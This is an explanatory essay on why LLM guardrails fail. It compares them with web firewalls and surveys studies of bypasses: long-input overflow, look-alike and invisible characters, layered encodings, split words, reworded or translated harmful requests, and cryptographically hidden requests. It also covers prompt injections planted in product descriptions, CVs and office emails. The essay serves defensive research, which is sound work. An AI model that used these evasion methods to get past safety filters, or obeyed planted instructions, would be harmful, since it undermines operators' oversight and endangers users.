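Developers keep guardrails small so that they answer quickly, and small models usually accept less text at once. *Prompt Overflow* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Meta's Llama Prompt Guard 2, which processes 512 tokens at a time, or roughly 400 English words. GPT-5.1, which such a guardrail might protect, accepts up to 400,000 tokens.

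Guardrails handle long inputs in two ways. Some truncate the input and check only the beginning, a gap that Cloudflare's WAF also had with long requests. Others split the input into segments, score each one separately, and usually use the highest score. They check every word but, unlike the model, never process the text as a whole. Zhou and colleagues found that guardrails from several developers blocked harmful requests in short form but let them through in long inputs, and that the models behind the guardrails could still understand the requests.

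Checking an input in segments also produces more false alarms. An input that fills GPT-5.1's limit takes up 782 segments of 512 tokens. If the guardrail wrongly flags one harmless segment in 1,000, and these errors are independent, it will flag 1 − 0.999⁷⁸², or about 54%, of harmless inputs of that length. The operator can raise the score required for blocking, but then the guardrail misses more attacks.

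The obvious fix is a guardrail that accepts as much text as the model, but each check then takes more computing power and time. An operator can also limit the length of the input the model accepts. A shop's chatbot can refuse messages longer than a few hundred words because customers seldom need more to describe a problem with an order, but a service that summarises contracts has to accept long documents.

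### Four web remedies and their counterparts

| What went wrong on the web | Counterpart of the remedy for a guardrail |
|---|---|
| One username or path had several spellings | Compare the raw text with its canonical form |
| The WAF and the framework parsed a form differently | Test that both tokenizers treat Unicode alike |
| IIS decoded a path again after checking it | Decode until nothing changes, and check each result |
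| The WAF stopped reading before the application did | Show the guardrail everything the model will read |

#### Comparing the raw text with its canonical form

A chatbot cannot refuse every message that canonicalization changes, as Spotify briefly did with usernames, because ordinary messages contain curly quotation marks, accented letters that can be encoded in two ways, and emoji held together by invisible joiners. It can apply a narrower rule against invisible characters in the middle of English words and single words that mix Latin and Cyrillic letters, since both have few innocent explanations. The operator can also run the guardrail on the original and canonicalized versions and block the message if either looks unsafe, but this doubles the computation, and a false alarm on either version blocks the message.

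The operator then has to choose which version to send to the model. They can send the canonical one, as HTTP-Normalizer does with web requests, but only if canonicalization preserves the meaning. For example, collapsing repeated spaces does no harm to a customer complaint but can break a Python program, where indentation is part of the code. A reasonable compromise is to make a few safe changes to the text the model receives, and have the guardrail check both that text and a more heavily canonicalized copy.

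#### Testing that both tokenizers treat Unicode alike

A guardrail's developers can run the kind of exhaustive search that rain forest puppy ran against IIS, and do it before an attacker does. They put each of Unicode's roughly 160,000 characters into a sample word, run the guardrail's tokenizer and the model's on it, and turn the tokens back into text. They list every character that one tokenizer keeps and the other drops or replaces, and the operator removes or converts those characters before either program receives the text.

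The search covers only single characters. There are more than 25 billion possible pairs, so developers would have to choose which combinations to try. The search also checks only whether the same characters reach both programs. Even if they do, a guardrail may still fail to recognise a word that the model understands.

#### Decoding until nothing changes

Louck, Dvir and Stulman (2026), in *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision*, built a scanner for software agents that shop and pay on a person's behalf under AP2, a payment protocol from Google. A dishonest merchant can plant an instruction to the agent in a product description, so the scanner checks merchants' text before the agent reads it. It looks for suspicious phrases, compares the text with a small set of ordinary product texts, and searches for details that such an attack can hardly leave out, such as the name of a payment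 function.

The researchers report that the scanner detected seven of ten kinds of disguise and unusual formatting without any separate decoding, including look-alike letters and invisible characters. It missed two encodings that a program has to undo before the text is readable, and it only partly handled identifiers scattered over several fields. They identify the missing step in each case as decoding the text or joining the fields before scanning.

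They did not test text encoded more than once. They write that to catch it, a scanner would have to apply each of its decoders repeatedly until the text stopped changing, and scan the result at every level. They describe this as an extension they have not built.

Unlike a web filter, a scanner that checks every level of decoding does not have to know where the interpreter stops, but it raises more false alarms. If an engineer pastes an encoded line from a server log and asks what it means, the scanner may block the question because of text it finds after three rounds of decoding. The scanner also needs limits on the number of rounds and the size of the output. Most decoding shortens the text, so the process eventually ends, but decompression lengthens it, and an attacker could use this to exhaust the scanner's memory.

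Louck and colleagues tested their existing scanner, without the repeated decoding, for false alarms. It blocked none of 1,000 ordinary shopping carts, but it blocked six of 50 harmless texts that were harder to judge. That is 12%, though with so small a sample the true rate could be about 6% to 24%. Two of the six were Hebrew policy texts that used words of obligation, two were code samples that mentioned payments, and two were tutorials with numbered steps. A WAF makes the same mistake when it blocks a student's question about `DROP TABLE`.

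Text decoded inside the system needs a check too. *Unvalidated Trust* (Schwarz, 2025), an analysis of 41 ways in which systems built on language models fail, recommends treating decoded text as untrusted and sending it back through the policy check before anything acts on it. Microsoft's 2001 patch for IIS followed the same principle. Schwarz did not measure how well this approach works for language models.

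Microsoft's engineers could read the code and count how many times IIS decoded a path, but nobody can do this for a language model, because decoding is a learned ability and whether it happens depends on the model and the rest of the prompt. Schwarz tested four models in August and September 2025, scoring separately whether a model recovered a hidden text and whether it then produced the kind of output the text called for. In several settings, the models that were better at recovering the text were also more likely to produce that output, though Schwarz notes exceptions. An unchanged guardrail's list of decoders can therefore become incomplete when the operator switches to a more capable model.

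#### Showing the guardrail everything the model will read

A guardrail that checks only the customer's message misses whatever the application adds afterwards, which may include earlier messages, retrieved documents, tool results, and text that another program has extracted from a picture or recording. Schwarz warns that designers commonly treat such extracted text as neutral. Stored text can also return to the model later without a new check, as in second-order SQL injection.

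The safest place for the check is after the application has assembled the whole input and just before the model receives it, much as SQLCheck inspected finished database commands. The application also has to mark the origin of each part for the guardrail, as SQLCheck marked user input, or the guardrail cannot distinguish a recruiter's instructions from a candidate's CV.

### What normalization achieved in tests

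#### A detector of AI-written text

Unlike a guardrail, Mady and colleagues' program judges whether a person or a language model wrote a text. People who want to pass off AI-written text as their own can alter its characters in ways readers don't notice, much as an attacker might to get past a guardrail.

The researchers normalized text by replacing look-alike letters listed in a table, simplifying punctuation, and removing accents, invisible formatting characters and extra spaces. They could apply this to the detector's training examples, to the texts it later classified, or to both. They trained a version for each combination and tested it on 672,000 texts, many of them altered in one of several ways. The figures below are the shares of AI-written texts that the detector caught when its threshold was set to wrongly flag 1% of human-written texts.

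| Training examples | Texts to judge | Detected |
|---|---|---|
| normalized | raw | 79.5% |
| raw | raw | 93.8% |
| normalized | normalized | 94.5% |
| raw | normalized | 96.6% |

Normalizing the texts to be classified helped in every comparison, but normalizing the training examples hurt because the collection contained altered copies of the same texts. Three of the alterations changed only characters, so normalization turned those copies back into the originals and deduplication removed them, leaving 1,223 of 1,892 entries in one sample. The detector was therefore trained without such altered texts and did badly on them when they weren't normalized.

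Almost all of the gain came from two types of alteration, look-alike letters and invisible spaces. Normalization did little for the other types, which included paraphrase. A detector trained on raw text found about 86% of the AI-written texts with look-alike letters and 74% of those with invisible spaces. With normalization it found 97% of both, the same share as for unaltered texts. The paper's abstract reports a much larger gain, from 11% and 1%, but its baseline is a detector trained on normalized text, so that gain combines the effects of two changes.

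Each version is the result of a single training run, and three runs of one version differed by almost 11 points, so the two-point difference between the last two rows of the table is unreliable. The 14-point difference between the first two rows is firmer evidence. An operator who buys a ready-made guardrail may not know how its developers prepared their training text, and should find out before deciding whether to add a normalization step.

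Normalizing the input left the scores the same to four decimal places on two other collections, which contained no altered characters. Operators can add this step without retraining anything, and it seems to do no damage for English text, the only language in the data. However, it removes the joiners that Persian and many emoji need.

A detector of AI-written text also has an easier target than a guardrail. It has to recover the text as a human reader perceives it, and no program acts on the recovered text. A guardrail has to work out how the model will interpret the text. Humans and models usually read look-alike letters the same way, but a character that is invisible to a human may still reach the model as a token.

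#### Four classes of bypass

For language models themselves, Maloyan (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models*, a doctoral thesis, examined attacks from a 2024 competition in which contestants tried to extract a secret from a defended model. Maloyan sorts the successful attacks into four classes and names a remedy for each:

- Some contestants laid a request out as program code. The defender should put the formatting into a canonical form before filtering.
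- Others replaced characters with numeric codes, which the defender should decode.
- Others split words into parts, which the defender should join together again.
- The remaining attacks presented a forbidden request as part of a permitted task. Every character is already in its ordinary form, so normalization changes nothing. Maloyan recommends system instructions that strictly separate the operator's part of the prompt from the user's.

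Maloyan's conclusion that normalizing the input neutralizes all the classes except the last is probably too strong. In the thesis's examples of numeric codes and split words, the disguised text is in the model's answer, so a guardrail that normalized only the prompt would miss it. Joining split words is also less exact than decoding. A percent-encoded character has one correct reading, but no rule determines whether "car" and "pet" in neighbouring cells of a table are two words or one. Even if normalization did neutralize three of the four classes, it would not necessarily stop three quarters of attacks, since Maloyan does not report how common each class is.

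The tested defence had three layers: instructions to the model, a filter written in ordinary code, and a filter that uses a second language model. Attacks succeeded about 90% of the time without the defence and 15% to 25% of the time with it. These figures cover all three layers together, so they do not measure what normalization contributed. The models were GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, which are several generations old, and Schwarz's results suggest that a newer model may understand more disguises. No combination of filters stopped all four classes at once.

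### Which part is ordinary parsing?

A failure is a parsing failure if an engineer can specify the text that the guardrail and the model should both have received without judging its purpose. Mismatched tokenizers, invisible characters, fields that the guardrail fails to join, input beyond its limit, and documents that the application adds after the check all cause parsing failures. Operators can fix these with ordinary code and test the fixes automatically.

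Guardrail vendors may find this easier than WAF vendors did, because most chatbots run on a limited number of models. Many developers publish their tokenizers, so a vendor can test against each one. If a tokenizer is private, the vendor has to experiment from outside, as Akhavani and colleagues did with commercial WAFs. Vendors would have to repeat the work whenever a new model comes out, which now happens every few months.

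Encoded text is only partly a parsing problem. Engineers can write decoders for known encodings, which stops attackers who reuse them. But no list of encodings can be complete, because what counts as an encoding depends on what the model has learned to read.

Some attacks contain nothing to decode. Louck and colleagues describe a merchant who leads the agent to a more expensive purchase by making a false but ordinary claim about a product, without any instruction or disguise. Partly for this reason, they treat text scanning as a secondary defence and rely mainly on checking the purchase against what the shop displayed and what the customer authorized. A cart that results from the false claim still passes those checks, so they would have the agent ask the customer before it spends more than the request required.

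## Does natural language have a canonical form?

Suppose a bank's chatbot may explain how savings and shares are taxed but may not advise customers about their own tax. One customer asks, "Should I sell my shares before the tax year ends?" Another asks whether it would be smart to get rid of some shares by then. A third writes that his brother has shares and wonders what to do with them before the deadline. These messages contain nothing to decode, and the bank wants its guardrail to treat all three alike.

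A web filter would convert equivalent inputs into one agreed text and judge that text. Nobody has a reliable way to do this for ordinary sentences. Applying the three conditions for a canonical form (uniqueness, stability and fidelity) to the customers' questions shows the obstacles.

### Three conditions and a question about tax

Uniqueness means that equivalent inputs get the same form, so someone first has to determine which inputs are equivalent. An engineer can test whether two paths open the same file, and the Unicode Consortium publishes a list of which characters are equivalent. No specification lists the sentences equivalent to "Should I sell my shares before the tax year ends?"

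Equivalence also has to carry over from one pair to the next. If a gate gives A and B the same form, and B and C the same form, then A and C share that form too. Similarity of meaning does not work like this:

1. Should I sell my shares before the tax year ends?
2. Is it a good idea to sell shares before the tax year ends?
3. Why do people sell shares before the tax year ends?
4. What changes when the tax year ends?

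Each question is close to the one before it, but the bank forbids answering the first and welcomes the last. The gate needs a cutoff somewhere in between, and two sensible people might put it in different places.

Researchers who need sets of paraphrases run into the same difficulty. For *Guarding the Meaning*, a study of guardrail models, Pinneri and Louizos (2025) asked a language model to judge whether two sentences meant the same thing. They checked it on 1,379 pairs that people had rated for similarity from 0 to 5, and counted a rating of 4 or more as equivalent. Only 64% of the pairs the model accepted met that standard. Keeping only its most confident decisions raised the share to about 92%, but the model then found fewer than 7% of the equivalent pairs. Their examples of paraphrases include "Don't let anyone in" and "Prevent any unauthorized access", although the second allows in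 anyone with permission.

Rephrasing by a language model is not stable, because the model will usually change a sentence again if asked to rephrase its own output. Spotify fixed this problem for usernames by refusing any that a second pass of canonicalization changed, but a chatbot that applied the same rule would refuse almost every message.

Fidelity requires the interpreter to treat the original and the canonical form the same way. If a program shortens the first customer's question to "selling shares before the tax year ends", it drops "should I", the two words that made it a request for advice.

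### The same words from different people

Even a perfect canonical form for sentences would leave out context that the gate needs. "Should I do it before April?" is harmless if the customer has been discussing a change of address, but it is a request for tax advice if they have been discussing shares. The bank may run an internal chatbot for its own tax advisers, who are allowed to ask for such advice. The gate would have to canonicalize the whole situation, including the user's role and the earlier messages.

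Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Safety-Aware Contrastive Decoding for Contextual Safety in Multimodal Large Language Models*, studied a visual version of this problem. They cite the question "How do I run faster?", which is ordinary in a park but alarming beside a cliff. In one test, they gave a small open model questions paired with pictures of safe or unsafe scenes. In conversation, the model responded appropriately to 94% of the questions with safe scenes but only 7% of those with unsafe ones. These figures hardly changed when the researchers replaced every picture with a blank, so the model had been relying almost entirely on the words. A gate that receives only the customer's latest message also has to decide from the words alone.

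What counts as unsafe also varies from place to place. BABELSAFE (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) is a test collection based on rules from 17 regional sources of AI regulation in 13 language settings. The researchers worked in each original language because they think machine translation often loses local expressions and cultural meaning. Five language models labelled each example as safe or unsafe under the relevant rule, and the researchers kept only examples on which at least four agreed. Even on these examples, human annotators agreed with the labels only 81.6% of the time on average.

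### What rewording does to a model's answers

If language models treated all paraphrases alike, the lack of a canonical form would matter less. *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (Zhou, Yao and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 370 harmful requests from two public collections. Each request was prepared in five forms: the standard English wording, a paraphrase, a Chinese translation, an English sentence with some phrases in Chinese, and an indirect or hypothetical question. Five models each received all 1,850 texts. A model from another company judged whether each answer gave useful help with the harmful request, and a human annotator who labelled 185 of the answers mostly agreed with it.

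The first three columns of figures show the share of the 370 requests that got a harmful answer. The last column comes from a separate test with 250 harmless requests.

| Model | Standard wording | Worst single form | At least one of five forms | Harmless requests refused only when reworded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 7.6% | 13.5% | 16.8% | 6.0% |
| GPT-4o | 5.4% | 7.0% | 12.4% | 6.0% |
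| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15.1% | 15.1% | 20.5% | 14.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 14.9% | 14.9% | 27.8% | 10.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 18.9% | 20.0% | 25.1% | 18.0% |

No form was the most dangerous for every model. Six of the 20 comparisons between a reworded form and the standard one showed a statistically significant difference, and in most of those six the rewording made the model safer. But the models failed on different requests in different forms, so between 5% and 13% of the requests got a safe response in the standard wording and a harmful one in some other wording.

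Chance does not seem to explain this. The researchers sent the standard wording to two of the models five times at the lowest randomness setting, and no request handled safely at first got a harmful answer on a later try. The changes also went in both directions, as the last column shows.

The study is limited because three of the four rewordings relied on the same machine translation service, all five models are at least a generation old, and the researchers tested the models' own refusals rather than a separate guardrail. Even so, the results show that two of the conditions for a canonical form conflict. Let x and y be two wordings that people consider equivalent, and suppose that the model refuses x and answers y, so that I(x) ≠ I(y). If a canonicalization function c gives both the same form, the model responds to c(x) and c(y) in the same way. Its response to at least one of them therefore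 differs from its response to the original wording, which violates fidelity. A function that merges all the wordings people consider equivalent cannot be faithful to such a model.

An operator may accept the loss of fidelity, as Handley and colleagues did with some network traffic. If the gate forwards the rewritten message, the gate and the model at least process the same text.

### The same request in ten languages

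A gate might translate every message into English before judging it, which again raises the question of whether the two versions are equivalent. In *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026) measured how similarly models respond to the same requests in different languages. "Guardrails" in the title refers to the models' own refusals. The study put 315 requests in ten languages to 61 model configurations and collected ten answers to each, about 1.9 million in all. The configurations came from 16 basic models from five companies, most of them run at several settings for randomness.

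To separate the possible causes of a failure, the researchers borrowed a statistical method from school testing, where it distinguishes a pupil's ability from a question's difficulty. Here the model is the pupil, and a safe response is a correct answer:

P(safe) = σ( α [ (θ + δ) − (β + γ + τ) ] )

The function σ turns any number into a probability. θ is the model's general safety, and δ adjusts it for the language. β is the difficulty of the request in English, and γ is the difficulty of the language overall. α measures how sharply the request separates safer models from less safe ones. τ is the extra difficulty specific to this combination of request and language. If translation preserved everything that affects a model's response, τ would be close to zero.

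Of the 275 requests compared, 44% were harder to handle safely in Javanese than in English, and 34% were harder in Swahili. The share was between 17% and 27% in the other seven languages.

Earlier research had found that models are least safe in languages with little training text, such as Swahili. Many GPT models followed that pattern, but 22 of the 61 configurations failed most often in English. Those 22 included all 16 Grok configurations and all four from DeepSeek, so they represent far fewer than 22 separate models. The researchers found that Grok had failed to understand the other languages in about 2% of cases, too few to account for the difference. Translating everything into English is therefore not a safe default for every model, though a separate guardrail trained mostly on English might still benefit from translation.

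Poor translation explained only about 1% of the variation in τ, but it mattered a great deal in a few cases. In one, "hot-wire a car" was translated as "warm a car", so the question was no longer about theft. Native speakers of Chinese, Thai and Bengali rated 945 translations and found 40 poor or unintelligible, which surprised the researchers because the collection was presented as natively translated.

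Good translations could also change a request. The native speakers examined 30 translations they had rated perfect but whose τ was extreme. In 12, they found a cultural or conceptual mismatch, such as a reference to an institution that exists only in the United States or a phrase that sounded less threatening in the other language. Thirty examples are too few to show how common this is.

### Rewriting the input before judging it

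Paraphrasing is the closest substitute for canonicalization that engineers have tried. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2023) tested it by having GPT-3.5 rewrite each prompt before it reached one of three small open models. The attack, also from 2023, depended on an exact sequence of odd characters. The table shows how often the models complied with harmful requests.

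| Model | With the attack | Attack, then paraphrase | Plain request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 79% | 5% | 5% |
| Guanaco | 96% | 33% | 31% |
| Alpaca | 96% | 88% | 95% |

For this attack, paraphrasing kept the request and removed the odd characters, roughly as decoding turns an overlong UTF-8 slash into an ordinary one. The model still had to refuse the plain request. Vicuna usually did, but Alpaca almost never did, so paraphrasing helped Alpaca little.

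The rewriting also lowered the models' performance on ordinary instructions, by roughly 10% for Vicuna and Alpaca and 15% for Guanaco. One cause may be that GPT-3.5 occasionally answered an instruction instead of rewriting it. Vicuna then received the answer as its prompt and thanked the user for the information. At the bank, the paraphraser might itself break the policy by answering the first customer with advice about shares, and the chatbot might then thank the customer for it.

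This happens because a rewriting model also interprets untrusted text. A percent-decoder only replaces codes with characters, whereas a language model can follow instructions in the text it is supposed to rewrite. Jain and colleagues showed that an attacker with full knowledge of the paraphraser could make it reproduce an attack intact, though they expected this to be much harder without that knowledge. An operator can reduce the danger by giving the rewriting model no tools and no access to private data, so that the worst it can do is produce bad text.

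How much of the message survives depends on the method. A paraphrase usually keeps the gist but loses the exact words, so it doesn't help a customer who wants a letter proofread or an error message explained. A translation usually keeps the statements but may lose idioms, tone or a local reference. In the study by Zhou and colleagues, the judging model rated the original intent as preserved in 91.9% of the paraphrases, 93.8% of the Chinese translations and 82.4% of the indirect questions. These percentages are approximate, because the same model also judged the answers.

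If a gate used that paraphrasing method, about one harmful request in 12 would lose its intent before the gate judged it. That does no harm if the model also receives the paraphrase, but if the gate forwards the original, it approves a mild text and the model receives the harmful one.

### A classifier that learns to ignore wording

A gate that can give the same verdict to messages with the same meaning does not need a canonical form. Its verdict V must satisfy V(x) = V(y) for equivalent x and y. Stability and fidelity no longer matter, because the gate rewrites nothing. A classifier might learn to do this from examples, much as people recognise a request for tax advice without first putting it into standard words.

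Existing guardrails have not fully learned to give paraphrases the same verdict. Pinneri and Louizos tested six open guardrail models, from the Llama Guard, Granite Guardian and ShieldGemma families, on sets of paraphrased answers. When a guardrail had confidently rated an answer safe, paraphrases changed its verdict less than 1% of the time. When it had confidently rated one unsafe, at least one paraphrase changed the verdict in 36% to 75% of cases, depending on the guardrail. The difference is large, although the number of answers confidently rated unsafe was probably small, since the results include round figures such as 50%, 60% and 75%.

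The researchers then trained the guardrails to be consistent. For each set of n paraphrases with safety scores p₁ to pₙ, they chose a common target p̂ and trained the guardrail to reduce the average distance from it:

L = (1/n) Σ |pᵢ − p̂|

When the target was the mean score, the guardrails became very consistent, but partly by rating more texts as safe, and their accuracy fell. A guardrail that called everything safe would be perfectly consistent. The researchers therefore used a more cautious target, which was near the lower scores when, for example, a few paraphrases scored much safer than the rest.

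This training reduced the rate of changed verdicts by about 58% on average, and accuracy on a separate test rose slightly for five of the six models. The larger Llama Guard model still changed its verdict in about a quarter of cases, down from 45%. The smaller ShieldGemma model became the most consistent of the six, changing its verdict in 6.5% of cases, but was right only 49% of the time. On styles absent from the training, such as legal jargon and pirate talk, most rates of changed verdicts fell, but the larger Granite Guardian changed its verdict on confidently safe answers more often than before.

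Training of this kind also depends on which sentences the researchers count as paraphrases. One of their sets contains "They are required to return to their respective national jurisdictions" and "They should go back to their own country." The untrained guardrail gave the first a middling score and rated the second clearly unsafe, a difference many readers would think correct. The trained version scored them much closer together. Differences in wording sometimes change the meaning that a guardrail should judge, so a classifier can learn to ignore too many of them.

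Pinneri and Louizos studied only natural variation in phrasing. Their results show that a classifier can become less sensitive to ordinary differences in wording, but not that it can withstand an attacker who keeps rewording a message until one version passes.

### Checking the answer after the model has interpreted the question

Microsoft fixed IIS by moving the path check to after all decoding had finished. The closest equivalent for a chatbot is to check the answer. The bank's three customers worded their questions differently, but the reply "Yes, sell them in March" is tax advice whichever question it answers. The gate no longer has to predict how the model will interpret the question, because the model has already done so. It also does not have to recognise the question's language or code, provided the answer is in plain text.

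The answer may still vary in wording, and the guardrails in the last study changed their verdicts when judging answers. But the gate should have less variety to handle, because the model usually writes the answer in its habitual style, while the customer chooses the words of the question.

Output checking works better against off-limits requests than against prompt injection. In the NCSC's example, a CV contains a hidden instruction to recommend the candidate. The model's output, "Invite this candidate to interview," is a normal answer from a recruitment tool, and its wording doesn't reveal why the model wrote it. If the model can also take actions, the checker has to inspect each one before it happens, because inspecting the final message would be too late.

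Even a chatbot's answer may not be the last step, because the person or program that receives it can transform it further. One of the proofs that filtering has limits relies on this possibility. IIS, by contrast, opened the file itself, so Microsoft knew when decoding had ended.

### What the impossibility proofs assume

In *LLM Censorship*, Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) use "censorship" to mean any method of restricting a model's inputs or outputs. They begin with programs. Rice's theorem states that no algorithm can correctly decide, for every program, whether it has a given property, if the property depends on what the program does rather than how its code is written, and some programs have it while others don't. So no gate can block every program whose behaviour is harmful and allow all the others.

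The theorem applies to idealised computers with unlimited memory. The researchers concede that it does not strictly apply to real models, whose inputs and outputs are bounded. It also does not rule out a cautious gate that refuses some harmless programs. The theorem hardly matters for a bank whose chatbot has no reason to handle programs.

Their other proof does cover bounded texts. Suppose the bank allows the chatbot to write "Our branch opens at nine" and forbids "Sell your shares in March." A customer and the chatbot could agree on a code in which the first sentence stands for the second, so that the allowed sentence delivers the forbidden advice. A gate that does not know their code would have to forbid the sentence about opening hours as well. The same reasoning applies to any other allowed sentence, so the gate must permit either every sentence or none.

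The proof needs several assumptions:

- The model can apply any code that the customer describes, without mistakes.
- The customer may know how to reverse the code, and the gate cannot find out whether this is so.
- A coded message counts as a breach of the policy if the customer can decode it.

The weak point in practice is that the customer does not know in advance what advice the chatbot will give, so the two cannot agree on a sentence to stand for it. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that the two would need a general code, such as a cipher. Simple ciphers produce scrambled letters, which a bank can block because its chatbot never needs to write them. That rule would not suit a programming assistant, which routinely handles encoded data. The researchers say that this proof covers only outputs, and that for inputs they have only the argument from Rice's theorem.

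They also describe a problem that doesn't depend on codes or disguises, in which a user asks for harmless pieces in separate conversations and combines them afterwards. A bank customer could ask the chatbot for the tax rates, the date the tax year ends and the rules on losses, all of which it may explain, and then work out the advice at home, though the bank would probably not mind in this case.

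Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, proved a result about inputs, using cryptography. It rests on the time-lock puzzle, a way of locking a message so that opening it takes a chosen amount of computing time. The version they use requires this calculation:

r^(2^t) mod n, where n = p × q

Here p and q are large secret primes, and "mod n" means the remainder after division by n. Someone who knows p and q can greatly shorten the calculation. As far as cryptographers know, anyone else has to start with r and square t times in a row, and adding more computers does not speed this up.

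In the proof, a harmful request is locked inside such a puzzle. A program that writes ordinary prompts makes many random choices between words. The locked request looks like random data, so it can determine those choices and still produce an ordinary-looking prompt. The language model recovers the choices from the text, solves the puzzle and carries out the request. A filter that runs much faster than the model cannot solve the puzzle in time, so it cannot distinguish this prompt from an innocent one.

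The proof assumes that time-lock puzzles are secure, that innocent prompts vary enough to hide the data, and that the filter is much faster than the model. The last assumption is realistic, since operators want guardrails to be small and cheap to run. The model is unrealistic because it has to contain the machinery for recovering and unlocking the hidden request. Ball and colleagues call its behaviour contrived, but they defend it by citing the 2016 theft of more than $60 million from the Ethereum cryptocurrency network, which exploited a flaw that experts had regarded as a theoretical curiosity. The theft shows that such flaws can be exploited in practice, but it does not make exploitation of this one likely.

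The result rules out a filter guaranteed to work for every possible model. It gives no estimate of how often a filter will fail with the models that companies train. A bank that trusts its supplier not to have built such machinery into the model learns little from the result about customers who reword a question.

The researchers extend their result to filters that can rewrite a prompt as well as reject it. They show that a hidden request can survive the rewriting if a suitable watermark, a hidden statistical mark in generated text, would survive the same kinds of edit. It is an open question whether the request would survive a full paraphrase, since nobody has a watermark that provably survives every change that preserves the meaning.

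The other extension covers output filters, even those allowed to run longer than the model, when the harm in an answer is itself too hard to compute. This might be the case for a complex business plan whose consequences nobody can foresee. Ball and colleagues note that an output filter is trivial to build where harm is easy to recognise. The harm in advice to sell shares in March is relatively easy to recognise.

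### When the attack is a plausible story

Most real attackers don't need cryptography. In OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026), Thomas Shadwell and Adrian Spânu write that early prompt injections could be as simple as a direct command to AI agents on a Wikipedia page. As models learned to resist such commands, the attacks came to resemble social engineering, in which con artists talk people into giving up money or information. Their example is a 2025 email that reads like routine office correspondence about a restructuring and asks the recipient's AI assistant to process an employee's details. It worked in half of the tests that used one particular user request.

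The email refers to a meeting the previous Thursday and claims that the assistant is authorised to do the work. The message alone cannot show whether the meeting took place or whether anybody gave permission. Shadwell and Spânu argue that an "AI firewall" faces the same problem as someone trying to detect a lie, often without the necessary context. Canonicalization would not help, because a true email and a false one could contain exactly the same words.

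The claim that the most effective attacks now look like this rests on OpenAI's own experience, and the post contains one example and no counts. OpenAI also has a reason to present the problem as old and familiar. In December 2025, the company compared prompt injection to online scams and called it "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" (Fortune, 2025).

The Decoder's *OpenAI admits prompt injection may never be fully solved* calls it misleading to compare prompt injection to scams. Con artists exploit inattention, trust and time pressure, and companies can train their staff to be careful, whereas prompt injection works because a language model cannot reliably distinguish its user's instructions from commands in the text it reads. On this view, the comparison shifts responsibility from the AI company to its users.

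The objection correctly explains why a model obeys a command hidden in a web page, the weakness David C of the NCSC described, but it does not explain everything the email did. Even if engineers made a model ignore every third-party instruction, it would still read that a meeting took place and might believe it, just as Louck and colleagues' shopping agent believed a merchant's false claim about a product. A filter cannot verify such claims by examining the text more closely, whether the model's weakness is technical or resembles a human one.

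Shadwell and Spânu therefore recommend limiting what a deceived agent can do. They compare the agent to a customer service worker who can give refunds. Some customers will try to mislead the worker, and the company expects some to succeed, so its computer system limits the refunds each customer can receive. To enforce the limit, the system only has to compare two amounts, whatever the customer said.

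## Can a language model have an allowlist or a parameterized query?

A refund limit reduces the damage after somebody has deceived an agent. Parameterized queries did more for databases because they kept the visitor's text from changing the command. No language model has this protection built in, but engineers can approximate it by having ordinary code fix the permitted actions before the model reads any untrusted text. This stops most prompt injection, but it prevents the agent from completing some tasks and does almost nothing about off-limits requests. An allowlist can help with those requests, but only if the operator is willing to replace open conversation with a fixed set of choices.

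### Why a model has no placeholder

A parameterized query works because a database executes commands but only stores or compares values. David C argues that a language model has no such distinction, because it only predicts the next token from the tokens so far. In his recruitment example, the recruiter's request and the candidate's CV reach the model as one sequence, so a hidden line in the CV can affect the prediction just as a line from the recruiter does.

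Engineers have tried to make models distinguish instructions from data, either by training them to give instructions priority over similar text in the data or by marking the data. David C accepts that these methods can make attacks less likely to succeed, but thinks prompt injection may never be preventable in the way SQL injection is. He is warier of blocklists, since an attacker can always rephrase. He advises buyers to distrust any product that claims to "stop" prompt injection.

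His argument rules out the kind of guarantee a database gives, but it does not show how often a well-trained model will fail. A model that predicts the next token can still learn to continue quite differently after a quoted question than after a question addressed to it.

### The confused deputy

David C suggests treating prompt injection as a confused deputy problem instead of a kind of code injection. In a confused deputy problem, a user tricks a program that has more rights than they do into using those rights for them.

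Suppose a program on a server saves a customer's report under whatever file name the customer chooses. The program also has permission to write to the company's accounts file, which customers may not touch. A customer can overwrite the accounts file by giving its name as the destination. The programmer can fix this by checking whether the customer, and not just the program, has permission to write to the chosen file. The fix works because the program knows which customer made the request.

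An AI agent that reads email and makes payments is harder to fix. When it sends the bank's software a request to pay an invoice, the request may come from the user's instruction, a stranger's email or both, but the software receives the same request in each case. Asking the model whose instruction it is following does not help, because a stranger who misled it about the invoice can also mislead it about that. David C calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy" for this reason.

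He advises developers to assume that an attacker who can get text to a model has direct access to every tool the model can use. He also recommends a rule from an online discussion between Baibhav Bista and Simon Willison, the programmer who named prompt injection. Under this rule, when a model processes text from someone, its rights should drop to that person's rights. An agent that reads email from strangers would then have only the rights its owner would give a stranger. If the remaining risk is unacceptable for a system, a language model may be the wrong tool for it.

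### Building the boundary into the model

Some researchers have tried to give the model itself separate channels for instructions and data. In *StruQ* (2024), an ordinary program called the front end puts the application's instruction and the untrusted data into separate sections of the input, and the model is trained to obey only the instruction section. According to *Defending Against Prompt Injection With a Few DefensiveTokens* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025), the trainers leave half of the examples unchanged and plant a stray instruction in the data section of the rest, so that the model learns to ignore such instructions. SecAlign, a later method, uses similar examples but trains the model to prefer the answer to the real instruction over the answer to the planted one.

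*StruQ* reports that its models resisted a wide range of hand-written attacks with little loss of quality on ordinary work. A paper by Chen and colleagues, which shares three authors with *StruQ*, compared several defences on four small open models. On the largest test collection, hand-written attacks succeeded 0.2% to 0.5% of the time against models with this kind of training, and more than 11% of the time against models protected only by extra wording in the prompt. The paper's own method, which adds five specially trained tokens to the start of the input, did about as well as the training. Attacks optimized by computer against the model were much harder to stop, and still succeeded 49% of the time, down from 95%.

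*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) reports that researchers who adapted their attacks to StruQ and SecAlign often got past both.

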